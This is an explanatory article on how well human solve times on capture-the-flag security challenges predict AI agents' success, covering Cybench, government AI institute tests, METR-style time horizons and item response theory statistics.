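# How well human solve time predicts AI success on security tasks

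## How human solve time came to measure the difficulty of security tasks

Evaluators usually measure how well an AI system can hack by giving it security puzzles and counting how many it solves. Most of the puzzles come from capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, where organisers hide a secret string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system or file, and contestants solve the challenge by finding it. The count means little to a reader who doesn't know how hard the puzzles were, so evaluators now also report how long people take to solve each one. They then describe the AI system in the same units, saying, for example, that it can do ten-minute tasks but rarely six-hour ones. This only works if human solve time predicts which tasks the AI system can solve. Early results suggested that it did so rather well, but later results are less clear.

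### Challenges, agents and what counts as a solve

Competitions sort their challenges into a handful of categories. Cryptography challenges contain a mistake in the use of encryption, which lets a solver recover a message or a key. In reverse engineering, the solver works out what a compiled program does. Web challenges involve attacking a website or web application. Binary exploitation, which players call "pwn", means taking control of a running program or the machine it runs on. Forensics involves investigating files, memory dumps or recordings of network traffic. Everything else goes under miscellaneous.

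The AI systems that attempt these challenges are agents, in which a language model runs commands on a computer over many steps, using the output of each command to choose the next. The software around the model, called a scaffold, supplies tools, instructions and some memory of earlier steps. When the agent submits an answer, a script compares it with the real flag. There is usually no partial credit, so nobody has to judge the quality of the hacking.

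A claim that an agent "can solve" a task is incomplete without the number of attempts it gets and the budget for each, and tests differ a lot in both. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a set of 40 CTF challenges from Stanford University, gave each agent a single attempt of at most 15 steps in its main test. In December 2024 the American and British governments' AI safety institutes published a test of OpenAI's o1 model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The American institute ran it on the same 40 challenges, with ten attempts at each and up to 100 messages per attempt. About 35% of o1's attempts succeeded, a score that evaluators call Pass@1. It solved 45% of the challenges at least once in ten attempts, which is Pass@10. More recently UK AISI, now called the AI Security Institute, has given agents five attempts per task, each with a token budget of 2.5 million, which caps how much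 text the model may read and write.

### Why evaluators wanted a clock

Competitions already measure difficulty by the points they offer for each challenge. But organisers set the points before anyone has played, and Zhang and colleagues objected that this makes them subjective. The same number of points may also represent different levels of difficulty in a student contest and a professional one. Difficulty can also be rated by the kind of person who could do the task. The British institute's reviewers used a scale that runs from "technical non-expert" through apprentice (one to three years in the profession) and practitioner (three to ten) to expert, with two levels above that for nation states. These labels are easy to understand, but they are coarse and also depend on a reviewer's judgment.

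Human solve time looks like a better measure of difficulty because it can be recorded and uses one scale across contests and categories. Policymakers can also understand "a task that takes an expert an hour" without knowing any cryptography. Petrov and Volkov (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* that head-to-head comparison with people is easier to interpret, and more relevant to policy, than a benchmark score. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, UK AISI defends human times as more objective than the alternatives and values them as a measure of autonomy from which it can draw trends.

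In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, popularized trends in the "time horizon" for software work, which is the human solve time at which a fitted curve puts an agent's chance of success at 50%. Within months, Peters (2025) applied the method to hacking in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*. Cybench had already used human solve times to measure the difficulty of security tasks.

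### Cybench and the eleven-minute line

The 40 Cybench challenges came from four professional-level competitions held from 2022 to 2024. Sixteen are cryptography, eight web, six reverse engineering, four forensics, four miscellaneous and two binary exploitation. Zhang and colleagues recorded the first solve time for each challenge, measured from the start of the competition, or from the release of the challenge, to the first team's correct answer. They chose challenges so that these times would be spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes.

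Cybench tested eight models on its 40 challenges. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven. No model solved any of the 29 challenges with first solve times above 11 minutes, in a total of 232 attempts. Even with three attempts per challenge and four different scaffolds, the two strongest models solved none of these challenges unaided. Cybench concludes that first solve time is a strong indicator of how hard a task is for agents.

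Only 31 of the 88 attempts on challenges with first solve times of 11 minutes or less succeeded, although Zhang and colleagues wrote that most did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to solve more than half of the 11 challenges in that range, and every model failed on three of them. Two cryptography challenges both had a first solve time of nine minutes, yet all eight models solved one and none solved the other. Above 11 minutes, a 20-minute challenge and a 25-hour challenge both scored zero, so the results can't show whether human time ranks the harder tasks correctly. The 2024 test showed that the agents of the day could do some very easy challenges and no others, a result that many rough measures of difficulty would also have predicted.

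By 2026 the problem had reversed, and some benchmarks had become too easy for frontier models. In April Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges it tried, in every one of ten trials. Infrastructure limits kept the company from running the other five. Anthropic judged the benchmark no longer informative enough about frontier models, and its later summary of Claude Mythos 5.1's cyber results cited other tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The same is happening to other benchmarks. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months", and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that CTF challenges as a class may be close to saturation.

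Useful evidence on whether human solve time predicts AI success comes from agents that solve some tasks and not others. If an agent fails nearly every task or solves them all, there is hardly any variation to predict.

### Four ways to time a person

"Human solve time" covers at least four different measurements.

First solve time, the measure used in Cybench, is the fastest team's time in a competition. Other things being equal, that time will be shorter when more teams compete. About 4,500 teams entered the Hack The Box competition that supplied 17 of the challenges, while about 830 entered Glacier, which supplied nine. The way the times were obtained also differs. Hack The Box, a security training company, published no first solves, so Zhang and colleagues looked up the eight teams that had finished every challenge and took the earliest timestamp among them, counted from the start of the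 event. A team that left a challenge until the evening and then finished it in ten minutes would have a timestamp of many hours. Taking the earliest of eight timestamps reduces this error but can't remove it. US AISI and UK AISI called such competition results a rough and noisy proxy for human difficulty.

Median participant time is meant to reflect a more ordinary solver. Petrov and Volkov, of Palisade Research, took it from a 2025 Hack The Box competition with more than 8,000 registered human teams. The time runs from when a participant first opens the challenge, by downloading its files or starting its server, until they submit the correct flag, so it excludes time spent earlier on other challenges. The measure still depends on which participants are counted. The event was open to everyone from casual players to professionals, and when Petrov and Volkov changed the share of top teams they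 counted as experts, their estimate of what AI could do also changed, but stayed within the same order of magnitude.

The most direct method is to hire experts and time them as they attempt the task. UK AISI has done this for over a third of the tasks in its own suite. For the rest, it relies on specialists' estimates of how long each task would take, which it accepts could be too high or too low. Estimates can also be skewed by the times they are based on. Peters, a software engineer without a background in offensive security, estimated times for two whole CTF collections with help from an AI model, using Cybench's first solve times as reference points. A reader then pointed out that a first solve time is the fastest in a group and so a poor guide to how long a typical expert would take. Peters agreed, and thought this might be a significant part of why the resulting time horizon was so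 short.

Peters found in mid-2025 that the best models had a 50% chance of solving six-minute tasks. Petrov and Volkov, using median participant times from March 2025, got about an hour, even though their competitors used older models. The way human time was measured can't explain the whole gap, because the tasks were different and Peters allowed only one attempt, with at most 25 tool calls, on the harder sets, while some competition entrants had spent weeks on their agents. Still, a tenfold difference between two estimates in the same unit, made a few months apart, is a reason to check whose solve times each estimate uses.

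### One task, several times

The spread shows up on single challenges too. MOTP, a web challenge in Cybench, has a listed first solve time of 52 minutes, which is an estimate by Zhang and colleagues. The organisers announced the first solves 4 hours 52 minutes into the competition, and a second wave of challenges had come out at the four-hour mark. Since the organisers had labelled MOTP easy, Zhang and colleagues assumed it belonged to that wave and subtracted four hours. The assumption is sensible, but without it MOTP would move from the middle of the benchmark to sixth-hardest of the 40 challenges.

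Solve time depends about as much on who is solving. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a study of how novices learn from CTF challenges, beginners needed an average of 3.0 hours for one challenge and experts needed 0.62 hours, with wide variation within both groups. When timing starts can matter far more. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) describes a contest in attacking AI systems and reports how long active teams took to get their first correct answer. The median was about 19 minutes from the moment a team launched its first challenge. Measured from the start of the contest, it was 13.6 hours, about forty times longer, mostly because people joined when it suited them.

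The very large solve times in *AIRTBench* (2025), another collection of challenges about attacking AI models, probably have a similar explanation. One challenge took people 41.6 hours on average, yet 82% of them solved it, and several models finished it in roughly a minute. Other challenges in the set average more than 2,000 hours, which is about a year of full-time work. It seems much more likely that people opened the challenge, went away and came back weeks later. If so, 41.6 hours overstates the work the first challenge required, and the models' speed on it is less impressive than it appears.

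Average solve times can also understate difficulty, because they leave out everyone who never finds the flag. Suppose ten people try a challenge. Three solve it, in one, two and three hours, and seven give up after eight. The average solve time is two hours, although most of the group could not solve it in eight. The harder the challenge, the more people drop out of the average, so the hardest tasks look quicker than they are. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a 2026 experiment with people of different skill levels, nearly all participants failed the more difficult attack chains, with or without AI help, so an average solve time would describe only the few who succeeded. Petrov and Volkov's median measures time to a submitted flag, so it has the same weakness. A first solve time avoids the problem because it needs only one success,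 but it describes only the best team.

### Right on average, wrong on the task

Even if human solve times were measured perfectly, two questions would remain. The first is whether agents succeed less often, on average, on tasks that take humans longer. The second is whether the human solve time of a particular task predicts whether an agent will solve it. Agents' average success could fall as human time rises even if human time predicted individual results poorly, just as taller people weigh more on average but height is a poor guide to any one person's weight.

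A wide range of task lengths makes it easy to get a positive answer to the first question. Peters's tasks run from half a second to 25 hours, and agents would almost certainly do better at typing a single command than at a day-long exploit. Someone deciding whether an agent can carry out one specific attack needs the answer to the second question. That answer depends on the difficulty gap, which is how much harder or easier a task is for AI agents than its human solve time predicts. Measuring the gap requires an estimate of each task's difficulty for AI that doesn't use human solve times. Evaluators get this estimate from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that infer difficulty from which agents solve which tasks.

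Large gaps between human and agent difficulty are reversals, in which a task is quick for people but hard for agents, or slow for people but easy for agents. UK AISI's staff acknowledge both kinds, and so does *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), which compares human teams with agents on the same challenges. Cybench has examples of each, most visibly in the o1 test of December 2024, when scores were in the informative middle range.

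| Cybench challenge | First solve time | Models that solved it, first test (one attempt each) | o1, December 2024 (ten attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent (forensics) | 4 min | 0 of 8 | 10 |
| Dynastic (cryptography) | 9 min | 8 of 8 | 10 |
| Glacier Exchange (web) | 9 min | 0 of 8 | 4 |
| Missing Bits (cryptography) | 9 min | 0 of 8 | 3 |
| SLCG (cryptography) | 29 min | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| Permuted (cryptography) | 42 min | 0 of 8 | 10 |
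| Delulu (binary exploitation) | 75 min | 0 of 8 | 10 |

US AISI and UK AISI noted that o1 did better overall on challenges with lower first solve times. Human solve time therefore predicted o1's success overall in this first test, but it would have been a poor predictor for these seven rows.

Some reversals, in which a task is quick for people but hard for agents, come from the test setup. The first team solved Urgent in four minutes, but all eight models in the original test failed it. When the American institute reran one of them, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a different scaffold, more steps and repairs to some of the challenges, the model solved Urgent nine times out of ten. Missing Bits is a better candidate for a real reversal. Under those easier conditions, o1 still failed it seven times out of ten but solved Delulu on every attempt, even though Delulu's first solve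 time was eight times as long.

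## The statistics of separate human and AI difficulty

No rule in which an agent's chance of success falls as human solve time rises can fit o1's results on both Missing Bits and Delulu. To measure how poorly such a rule fits, evaluators need a version that gives a probability of success for every task. Item response theory provides equations for this rule and for a measure of AI difficulty that doesn't depend on human solve times.

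### Difficulty set by the human clock

The usual rule uses odds instead of percentages. An agent that succeeds four times in five has odds of 4 to 1, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Log-odds of zero mean a 50% chance, and below zero the agent is more likely to fail than to succeed. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper behind the time-horizon trend, assumed that log-odds fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises:

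log-odds of success = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the task's human time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and the slope β is how much the log-odds of success drop each time t doubles. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the agent has an even chance of success. Fitting the curve means finding the h and β that make the agent's record of passes and failures most probable.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope on its software tasks at roughly 0.6, so each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An agent with that slope and a 60-minute 50% horizon has a 77% chance of success on a 15-minute task, which is two doublings below the horizon (log-odds of 1.2). It has a 23% chance on a 4-hour task, which is two doublings above (log-odds of −1.2). For an 80% chance, the task must be about 2.3 doublings below the horizon,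 or 12 minutes, which is a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues similarly found that their agents' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

As Kwa and colleagues point out, the equation is a standard formula of item response theory, which exam designers use, with log₂ h as ability and log₂ t as difficulty. Exam designers estimate a question's difficulty from the answers people give, whereas METR sets a task's difficulty from human solve time before any agent has tried it. Peters did the same for hacking tasks.

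Kwa and colleagues had practical reasons for basing difficulty on human time. An agent's horizon doesn't change when somebody adds another agent to the test, and it comes out directly in minutes. There are also far fewer numbers to estimate, which matters with 170 tasks and only a dozen or so agents. The drawback is that two tasks with the same human time must have the same difficulty, so under the usual curve, the opposite results on Cybench's two nine-minute cryptography challenges can only be luck.

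### Difficulty set by the agents' results

The simplest way to free the difficulty is the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician who proposed it in 1960. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, a review of the field, give its formula, which in log-odds is a subtraction:

log-odds of success = θ − b

The agent's ability is θ and the task's difficulty is b. A program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a grid that shows which agents solved which tasks, without using human solve times.

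The Rasch model relies on the strong assumption that the difference in difficulty between two tasks is the same for every agent. If one agent solves task A 80% of the time and task B 50% of the time, the tasks are 1.39 apart in log-odds. A weaker agent that solves A 50% of the time should then solve B 20% of the time. If it solves B as often as A, a single difficulty value for each task does not fully explain the results.

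The two-parameter model relaxes this by giving each task its own discrimination, a:

log-odds of success = a × (θ − b)

A task's discrimination is how sharply success on it separates stronger from weaker agents. If discrimination is zero, ability doesn't affect the result, and the task is useless for ranking agents. Suppose two tasks have the same difficulty, b = 0, but the first has a discrimination of 2 and the second 0.5. An agent with an ability of 1 solves the first task 88% of the time and the second 62% of the time, while an agent with an ability of −1 solves them 12% and 38% of the time. The first task is easier than the second for the stronger agent but harder for the weaker one, so which task is harder for AI may depend on the agent.

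(The slope in METR's curve belongs to the agent, while discrimination belongs to the task. Peters calls the hacking curves two-parameter IRT, but they also have one slope per agent. Multiple-choice exams often need a third parameter, for lucky guesses, which CTF challenges can do without because nobody guesses a flag.)

These models also treat attempts as independent once ability and difficulty are known, but repeated attempts by one agent at one task often aren't. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, whereas independent runs along the usual curve would have produced about 60%. Some of that excess would be expected if tasks of the same human length differ in difficulty for AI. It also means that ten attempts by one agent provide much less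 evidence about a task than ten independent observations would.

### The gap between the two

Once AI difficulty is free, human time can come back in as something that may or may not explain it. Statisticians call this explanatory item response theory. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) traces it to a 1973 model by Fischer, in which features of a question, such as the operations it requires, determine its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's version uses human time and the task's family, meaning a group of similar tasks:

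AI difficulty = f(log₂ t) + family effect + remainder

The function f converts human time into the AI difficulty of a typical task of that length. It can be nonlinear, but it can't decrease as human time increases. The family effect is a shift shared by related tasks, which in security might be challenges built around the same kind of flaw or written by the same author. The remainder is the difficulty gap, which is specific to each task and positive when the task is unexpectedly hard for agents. An evaluator who knows only the human time will misestimate AI difficulty by the sum of the family effect and the difficulty gap. METR's usual curve is the special case in which f is a straight line and the other two terms are zero.

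The earlier example shows how much a gap between human and AI difficulty can matter. The agent still has a 60-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6, but now the 15-minute task is three doublings harder for AI than its human time predicts, and the 4-hour task is three doublings easier. For the agent, the 15-minute task is therefore as hard as a typical 2-hour task, and the 4-hour task is as hard as a typical 30-minute task.

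| Human solve time | Chance predicted from human time | Difficulty gap | Equivalent length for the agent | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 3 doublings harder | 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 3 doublings easier | 30 minutes | 65% |

The agent is now nearly twice as likely to solve the task that takes people sixteen times as long. A gap of two doublings on each task would have made the chances equal.

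Gaps between human and AI difficulty can change AI success on individual tasks without removing the average trend. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks are three doublings harder for AI than their human time suggests and half are three doublings easier. The agent solves 35% of the harder 15-minute tasks and 95% of the easier ones, or 65% overall. At 4 hours, it solves 35% overall. Success still falls with human time and the 50% horizon is still an hour, but the slope across all tasks is only about 0.32 per doubling, roughly half what it was without the gaps. The 80% horizon drops from 12 minutes to about four because the agent now usually fails some short tasks. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that 80% horizons should account for this variation between tasks, and a statistician who works with METR agreed.

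METR fitted its 0.6 across many tasks, so the figure probably already includes some of this flattening. If evaluators knew each task's true AI difficulty and fitted against that, the slope would be steeper, and a gap of three doublings would change the agent's chances by more than the table shows.

Any error in the human time also shows up in the measured gap. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four, or two doublings. If nobody has timed a task, a gap of two doublings may reflect only a poor estimate of the human time.

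The choice of people to time can produce even larger gaps. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on some real chores from METR's own code, which took outside contractors 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One chore took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93, and the models failed it in all 30 runs. Those failures are very surprising for a 5-minute task, but not for a 93-minute one, which is over four doublings longer. The agents' results generally fitted the contractors' times better, though there were only a handful of chores. A security challenge timed by a champion team could easily show the same kind of gap.

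### Four measures of prediction

Researchers use several numbers to say how well human time predicts AI results, and the numbers aren't interchangeable.

Rank correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 if the tasks that take people longer are always harder for AI, 0 if there is no relation, and −1 if the order is exactly reversed. It requires no assumption about the shape of f, but it ignores how far apart two tasks are, so a swap between two nearly equal tasks can count as much as a swap that matters.

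R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a line fitted to another quantity explains. Kwa and colleagues report an R² of about 0.8 between the logarithm of a task's human time and its success rate averaged over all their models. They also note that tasks with the same human time "vary widely in difficulty for models". Both can be true because the tasks take humans from one second to 30 hours, and a gap of a few doublings between human and model difficulty is small compared with that range.

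Peters reports McFadden pseudo-R² values between 0.25 and 0.40 for the hacking curves. These measure how much better a curve predicts individual passes and failures than the agent's overall success rate does. Individual results include luck that no measure of difficulty could remove, so the values can be low even when human time predicts the chances of success perfectly. In the worked example without gaps, with equal numbers of 15-minute and 4-hour tasks, human time gives exactly the right chances, 77% and 23%, but the pseudo-R² is only 0.22. Peters's much lower figures therefore don't show whether human time predicts hacking less well than software work or equally well.

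The slope is easier to interpret. METR decided that a time horizon has little meaning when more than half the models on a benchmark have slopes below 0.25. A slope that low means that doubling the task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. METR's test on video questions shows the problem. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of half an hour to an hour. Extending that trend in a straight line puts the model's 50% horizon beyond 1,000 minutes, which reflects the flatness of the line more than the model's ability. Intuitive measures of a task's size can also fail to predict success at all. On a set of freelance programming jobs, o1's success had no significant relation to what the jobs paid.

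In the strictest test, an evaluator sets some tasks aside, fits the curve to the rest, and scores its predictions for the tasks set aside. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted chance and the result, with a pass counted as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% scores 0.25. In the worked example without gaps, predictions from human time score about 0.18. With the gaps from the table, they score 0.40, much worse than always predicting 50%. The log score, a related measure, penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

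Fitting the curve to one of two near-identical tasks makes the other much easier to predict, so METR holds out whole families of tasks at a time. METR compared about a dozen kinds of curve, and one that gave every agent the same slope predicted best. Separate slopes fitted more noise than real differences between agents. For security tasks, the most useful comparison would be between a model that uses human solve times and one that uses only each agent's overall ability, because the difference in their scores measures what the human times contribute.

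#### What a narrow range does

Rank correlation and R² both fall when the tasks are similar in length, even if the difficulty gaps stay the same. Suppose AI difficulty is the base-2 logarithm of human time plus a gap with a standard deviation of two doublings. If tasks are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale from one second to four hours, human time has a standard deviation of about four doublings, and R² is 16 / (16 + 4), or 0.80. If only the tasks between 20 minutes and 3 hours 40 minutes are kept, the standard deviation of human time shrinks to one doubling, and R² falls to 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.20. Over Cybench's range, from 2 minutes to 25 hours, the same gaps would give an R² of about 0.65.

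So a high R² across a very wide range of task lengths is weak evidence about how two challenges of about an hour each will compare for an AI, and a low R² within a single competition is equally weak evidence that human time is useless as a predictor. The typical gap between human and AI difficulty, in doublings, would be easier to compare across studies than a correlation, but hardly any studies report it.

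A narrow range doesn't automatically shrink the slope in this way, but it makes the slope much harder to estimate. Saturation is a separate problem. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, METR found that success seemed to depend strongly on human time for the weaker GPT-4 Turbo but only weakly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got most of the questions right. METR warns that these slopes are noisy because the question set is small and covers a limited range of lengths.

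### Finding tasks that are unexpectedly hard for one group

Test designers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A reading question about a topic that boys happen to know more about may be harder for girls who read just as well. The designers want to find such a question without mistaking an overall difference in reading ability for a flaw in the question. Their method, differential item functioning, compares people of equal ability from different groups. Chen and colleagues write it as an extra term in the two-parameter model:

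log-odds of success = a × (θ − b) + γ × group

The group variable is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If γ is zero, ability explains any difference between the groups on the question. Otherwise, the question is easier or harder for one group than their ability on the rest of the test suggests. With people as one group and AI agents as the other, γ is a kind of difficulty gap, measured against human success instead of human time.

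Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, tried this on a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 students and the 40-question mathematical part of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 candidates. Six chatbots sat each exam 20 times. For every question, the researchers measured ability by the number of other questions the person or chatbot got right, then checked whether people and chatbots of equal ability still differed in how often they answered it correctly. They also checked whether that difference changed with ability, and they excluded people whose scores fell in ranges where no chatbot scored.

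Students and chatbots did about equally well on the chemistry test overall, but their scores differed widely on some questions. On a question about particle diagrams, students scored 92% and the chatbots 48%. On a question about the conservation of matter, students scored 48% and the chatbots 98%. Experts who reviewed the flagged questions thought the chatbots avoided misconceptions that mislead students, but struggled with pictures, subtle wording and long chains of calculation.

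As a placebo test, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with a random sample of students and reran the analysis 50 times for each exam, so any question flagged was a false alarm. A simpler and more common technique, which sorts people into ability bands and compares the odds of a correct answer within each, raised false alarms on many questions. The regression method raised none on the entrance exam, but it wrongly flagged three chemistry questions in 8 to 11 of the 50 runs. All three barely separated strong students from weak ones, so the researchers recommend the regression method only for questions that do this reasonably well.

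However, the study's 120 chatbot results come from six models in three product families, with the older and newer versions forming two clusters of ability, so they are not equivalent to results from 120 independent test-takers. The study is good evidence that different questions are hard for chatbots and students, but weaker evidence about how large the difference would be for AI systems in general.

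A problem's surface features, such as its language, can greatly change how difficult it is for AI even when its logic stays the same. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares how difficult the same questions are for language models in English and in other languages. On a mathematics benchmark, 48% of questions were significantly harder or easier than the English results implied, and on a general-knowledge benchmark 32% were. Across both benchmarks, the average shift in difficulty changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points.

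A version for hacking would need people and agents to attempt the same challenges under comparable limits, with a record of who tried each challenge and failed. Competition leaderboards usually don't provide all of this. First solve times omit nearly all participants. A list of solves is better, but it doesn't show whether a team with no solve spent six hours on a challenge or never opened it. The agents and people would also need to overlap in ability, because an agent that outperforms every contestant can't be matched with a person of similar ability. The study would also need enough different agents that the result didn't depend on one model's behavior.

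Even a complete record of failures could overstate how hard tasks are for people, because some failures have causes other than difficulty. About half of the human attempts at METR's longer tasks succeeded, and Kwa and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the pay scheme, which rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to another task.

This method also can't detect a difference in difficulty that is the same for every challenge. If every challenge were three doublings harder for agents than for people, the results would look the same as if the agents were less able. Analysts get round this by choosing anchor items, which they assume are equally hard for both groups, and measuring the other items against them. No set of hacking tasks is obviously equally hard for people and AI. Without one, the analysis can show that web challenges are harder for agents relative to cryptography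 challenges, but not that either kind is harder for agents than for people.

### What the results leave undetermined

The same problem affects AI difficulty more generally, because the scale has no natural unit or zero point. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted chances of success unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the discriminations. An AI difficulty of 2.3 therefore means nothing by itself. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) and Nguyen and Fithian give the scale a meaning by tying it to human time, much as METR does.

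Gaps can then be expressed as doublings of human time. But f already accounts for the typical AI difficulty at each task length, so the gaps average roughly zero and can't show whether hacking is harder for AI than for people overall. The conversion to doublings also depends on the slope of f. Where f is nearly flat, as Nguyen and Fithian found for software tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, a small difference in AI difficulty corresponds to a very large difference in human time.

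If every agent solves a task, or none does, the results give very little information about its difficulty. When all the agents fail, the data set a lower limit on the difficulty but no upper one, and a task twice as hard would have produced the same results. Attempts with a nearly certain outcome also give little information. In the Rasch model, about 13 attempts at a task with a 98% success rate are as informative about difficulty as one attempt at a task with a 50% rate. In Cybench's first test, 32 of the 40 challenges were solved by none of the eight models and at least one was solved by all of them, so at most seven have a difficulty bounded on both sides. For this reason, Liu and colleagues excluded Cybench challenges that none of their models solved.

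The explanatory model still estimates a difficulty for such tasks, and this can mislead. When the agents' results provide little information, the estimate moves towards the typical difficulty of tasks that take humans the same amount of time. These estimates will lie close to the curve when plotted against human time, because the model used human time to make them. A fair test of prediction needs difficulties estimated without the human times, or predictions for tasks that the model hasn't seen.

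AI difficulty also depends on which AIs took the test. Item response theory avoids this problem only if one set of difficulties fits everyone. Textbook accounts, such as the one in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025), say that a strength of the theory is that a question's characteristics don't depend on the sample of people who answered it. But a human-AI gap means that one set of difficulties doesn't fit both groups, and one set may not fit all AIs either. If none of the tested agents had a way to view images, every image puzzle would be rated hard for AI, and one better tool could remove the gap.

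*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), which studies using language models in place of students to try out exam questions, explains that when the models are too similar, the estimated difficulties bunch together and become unreliable, especially for easy questions. Frontier agents released within a few months of each other may well be similar enough to cause this problem. Including older and weaker models spreads the estimates out better, but the estimates then partly reflect how hard the tasks were for older AI.

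Finally, a single number for each agent and each task may not be enough. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models in which tasks they completed, which suggests that tasks have a difficulty common to AI models. But some of that correlation comes from the wide range of task difficulty, since any two agents that can pick out a file by its name but can't do a day of engineering will succeed and fail on many of the same tasks.

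Suppose one agent is good at cryptography and bad at web attacks, and another is the reverse. Each solves 73% of the challenges in its strong category and 27% in its weak one. A one-number model sees two equally able agents and two equally hard categories, and it predicts 50% for everything. The multidimensional formula in Chen and colleagues fixes this by giving each agent several abilities and each task a separate weight on each of them:

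log-odds of success = d + a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + …

Here d is the task's baseline easiness, and a cryptography challenge would have a large weight on cryptographic ability and little or none on the others. An apparent difficulty gap may then turn out to be a mismatch between particular agents and a particular skill. But estimating more abilities requires more tasks, and Cybench has only 40. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that with 50 items a single odd one can distort the estimates, whereas 16,000 items can support many dimensions.

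## Timed task suites

Cybench has too few challenges and no very short ones, so it can't show how an agent's success changes between tasks that take people seconds and tasks that take them hours. Three projects have built task sets that cover more of this range. Peters, the software engineer behind the six-minute estimate, tested models on 552 tasks from five benchmarks in mid-2025. Peters later founded Lyptus Research, a small AI safety group in Sydney, which published a more careful study in April 2026 with 291 tasks and ten security professionals. UK AISI has a "narrow" suite of self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting a weakness. All three projects assign each task a human solve time, run agents on it and fit a curve in which success falls as human time rises.

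All three give a recent doubling time for AI horizons of about five or six months. This agreement is weak evidence that the human times are right, because if every human time were three times too long, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same.

### Where the human times come from

About two-thirds of Peters's tasks are terminal commands that take an expert at most four minutes, and often only a few seconds. The other 190 are CTF challenges: 100 from a platform for school students, 50 from a university contest and the 40 in Cybench. Only the Cybench challenges came with times from real competitors. For the shortest commands, Peters did some by hand and estimated the rest. For the remaining sets, Peters estimated a few times, asked one of Anthropic's Claude models to estimate more, reviewed its answers and repeated the process. Peters had hoped to recover real submission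 times from old competition websites, but most pages were missing or inaccessible.

As the tasks grew longer and more complex, Peters relied more on the AI model's estimates. A language model's estimate of how long a task takes people may partly reflect how hard the task is for language models. If so, the estimated times would predict AI success better than real human times do.

Peters has conceded that using first solve times as reference points may have made the horizon much too short. If elite teams were five times as fast as an ordinary professional on every task, correcting for this would raise the horizon from 6 minutes to 30 without changing the order of the tasks or the slope of the curve. The correction would greatly raise the estimate of the agents' capability, but it would matter much less for how well human time predicted their success, provided that elite teams have about the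 same advantage on every task.

In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) planned to pay a security expert for time estimates, check them against first solve times, and run each model three to five times per task. Peters also planned to add tasks based on flaws in real software, because every long task in the first study was a CTF challenge. Lyptus Research recruited professionals for its study with a notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, that offered paid work on tasks matched to each person's skills. The resulting times should therefore be closer to those of a suitable specialist than to those of a champion team. Clark, in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 452*, describes them as "time estimates calibrated by 10 offensive cybersecurity professionals", so many of the tasks probably have an adjusted estimate rather than a measured time.

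In a comment on Lyptus Research's funding appeal, *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, Joel Becker of METR called the study's baselines and estimates reasonable and thought the work compared favorably with UK AISI's. Becker knows this kind of measurement well, but he had also recommended the grants that paid for the study.

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of the Lyptus study, lists the range of human solve times in each benchmark. These ranges differ a lot from the ones Peters used a year earlier.

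| Benchmark | Kind of task | Human times, Peters | Human times, Lyptus |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | Very short terminal commands | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash | Turning English into commands | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF | Beginner CTF | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41 minutes |
| NYU CTF | University CTF | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
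| Cybench | Professional CTF | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |
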